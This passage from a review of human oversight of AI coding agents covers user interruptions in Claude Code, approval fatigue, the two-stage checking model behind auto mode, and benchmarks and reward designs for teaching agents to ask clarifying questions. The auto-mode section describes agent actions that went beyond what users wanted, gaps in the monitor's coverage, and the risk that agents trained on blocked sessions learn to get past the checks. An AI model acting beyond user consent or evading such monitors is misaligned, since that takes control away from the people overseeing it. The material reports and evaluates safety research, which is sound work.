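These two trends are compatible. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they let the agent run, they have to step in after it has started to go wrong. Experienced users therefore seem to move from answering the system's requests to deciding when to intervene, much like the operator of a robot arm. Anthropic interprets the rising interruption rate as a sign that these users are still paying attention.

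Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Approving each step is the default setting, so some of the change may just be users adjusting the product to their preferences. Users who reach 750 sessions within a few months may also have worked differently from the start. Software is easy to test after the agent has written it, so users in other fields may be slower to stop approving each step.

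The agent also starts many of the interactions by asking questions. Anthropic reports in its summary that when tasks are at their most complex, Claude Code's requests for clarification outnumber human interruptions by more than two to one, so the agent starts more of these exchanges than the user does. In the main text, Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Secondary accounts disagree about which comparison the figure describes, but both are correct.

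Neither comparison shows that it asks at the right moments, as Anthropic acknowledges. The most common reasons for stopping suggest that people and the agent contribute different information:

| Why Claude Code stops to ask | Share | Why people interrupt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent is slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
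| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They have enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They want to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they are asking for | 5% |

A language model assigned these reasons because privacy rules prevented researchers from reading the sessions. Nearly a third of interruptions supplied context or corrections. In some of those cases, the agent may have failed to detect that it needed to ask a question.

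The study measures how people use the agent. An interruption changes what the agent does in the rest of the session, but the study doesn't test whether it also improves the policy. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This resembles the falling intervention rate in Sirius, but the product and its users were also changing, and nothing in the data links the improvement to earlier corrections.

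### Approval fatigue and auto mode

Asking for approval before every action can give the user less control than it appears to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and that over time they stop looking closely at what they approve, which the company calls approval fatigue. The 93% doesn't prove fatigue, since most of the actions may well have been fine, but a person who approves almost every request has little reason to keep reading them.

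Auto mode lets a program answer most of the requests. It always allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project, which are easy to undo. A second language model checks everything else in two stages. The first stage decides quickly and blocks anything doubtful. The second reasons at length about what the first blocked and allows it if it seems harmless.

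The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something. It also doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could hide instructions. A separate program scans this content for signs of an attack before the agent reads it.

| Actions tested | Number | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
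|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocks a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Allows a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere | 1,000 | Allows a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless blocks, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday use and the least certain, because with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's history.

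When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. A rule starts the interaction with the user: after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and calls the user. If a developer later trained the agent on such sessions, the agent could learn to get past the checks, as some students did with their supervisors.

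Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise turn approvals off. For someone who reads every request carefully, it may be worse than manual approval, and the company advises against relying on it for critical systems. Anthropic gives no error rate for human approvers, so readers can't tell from its figures how auto mode compares with a tired approver.

### Testing whether agents know when to ask

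To avoid misunderstanding a task, an agent has to notice when information is missing and ask for it. Blocking dangerous actions doesn't help with this. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask, using 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. People removed or made unclear three to five pieces of information in each task, 1,131 in all. In one task, the agent has to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races without being told what "quick" means.

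The agent can't guess the missing details and usually discovers the gaps only once it starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written request. Asking the user to clarify everything at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

The agent can put questions to a simulated person, a language model that supplies a missing detail only if the question is about it. Trinh and colleagues score the questions by combining precision, the share of questions that were relevant, with recall, the share of gaps the agent resolved:

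Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and the agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, only four of which are relevant. Recall is 80% and precision is 8%, so the score is 14.5%.

The table shows the share of tasks each model completed in at least one of three attempts, first when it had all the information and then when it had to ask for what was missing.

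| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and mostly carried on with wrong assumptions. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only about a third were relevant. Claude sometimes submitted answers despite clear evidence that they were wrong.

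The test is strict, because a single unresolved gap fails the task. GPT-5.5, which Trinh and colleagues tested later, scored highest of ten models, at 29% across both kinds of task. Newer models may do better. In a follow-up, Trinh, Luu and colleagues also note that the original results came from a single harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and that many others have since appeared.

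The same model can ask too many questions in some conversations and too few in others. In a test where users referred ambiguously to objects, *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) found that an untrained model asked a question in 51.9% of the conversations that needed none, and asked none in 73.9% of those that needed one. Most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to a shopping cart, so a count of its questions would have overstated how cautious it was.

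### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. The reward has two parts:

- Each question earns 0.3 if it addresses an unresolved gap, and loses 0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats an earlier one.
- At the end, the agent earns the share of gaps it has asked about.

In a task with four gaps, an agent that asks five questions and finds three gaps earns 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45. One that finds all four but needs 20 questions earns 1.2 − 1.6 + 1 = 0.6, and one that never asks earns 0. A useful question adds 0.55 in this task, counting its share of the final reward, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance that a question is useful exceeds about 15%. That threshold is low for a busy user, who might not want to read six questions to get one that matters. A developer could make the agent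 ask less by increasing the penalty for questions that aren't useful.

Trinh and colleagues trained the model on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 new ones. Its questions became more relevant, it found more of the gaps and it completed more tasks, although it wasn't rewarded for completing them. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, but the gains were smaller. This suggests that the model learned something general about recognising missing information.

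Reinforcement learning can also train an agent to ask too few questions. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, one of five runs with a standard algorithm, GRPO, produced an agent that stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training conversations. Across all five runs, agents trained with GRPO answered correctly and at the right time in 66% of the conversations that needed two questions and 25% of those that needed three. Agents trained with the paper's own method reached 85% and 56%, almost always by asking until only one object could be the right one.

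A fixed penalty treats all questions as equally hard to answer. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, made the penalty depend on the user's effort. They rewrote precise requests as vague ones and had a language model play the user, with the precise version as its private knowledge. The reward adds three parts:

- Task success.
- Effort: a bonus of 0.05 if every question is easy, meaning that the precise request contains the answer. The agent loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer, and 0.5 for each one that would require the user to do research, such as looking through the code.
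- Preferences: a bonus of 0.05 for respecting the way this user likes to communicate, such as answering all questions at the beginning, and a penalty for each violation.

The table gives results for 488 vague requests to find the parts of a program that needed changing. A session counts as easy for the user if all the agent's questions were easy and the agent didn't give a wrong answer without asking anything.

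| Reward used in training | Task score | Sessions that were easy for the user | Sessions that followed the user's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Task success only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Task success and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| All three parts | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

Training on task success alone produced an agent that was just as good at the task but harder to work with. With all three parts, the agent learned to ask in every session that began with a vague request, up from half, and still rarely asked about precise ones. The average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 1.2 per session. Without the effort part, the agent increasingly asked questions that the user couldn't answer or had to research.

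Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work with the trained agent, the original model and GPT-5 on 100 software problems. The trained agent's overall rating was 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5, although GPT-5 solved 85% of the problems and the trained agent solved 71%. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and people judged the number of questions about right in 79%.

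But the real users also found that it asked more high-effort questions than the other two models, even though training had penalised these heavily. Some complained that the questions were generic, or that the agent repeated itself without making progress when they didn't have the details it asked for. The simulated user had judged effort by whether the original request contained the answer, and real people evidently found some of the questions harder than the simulated user had judged them to be.
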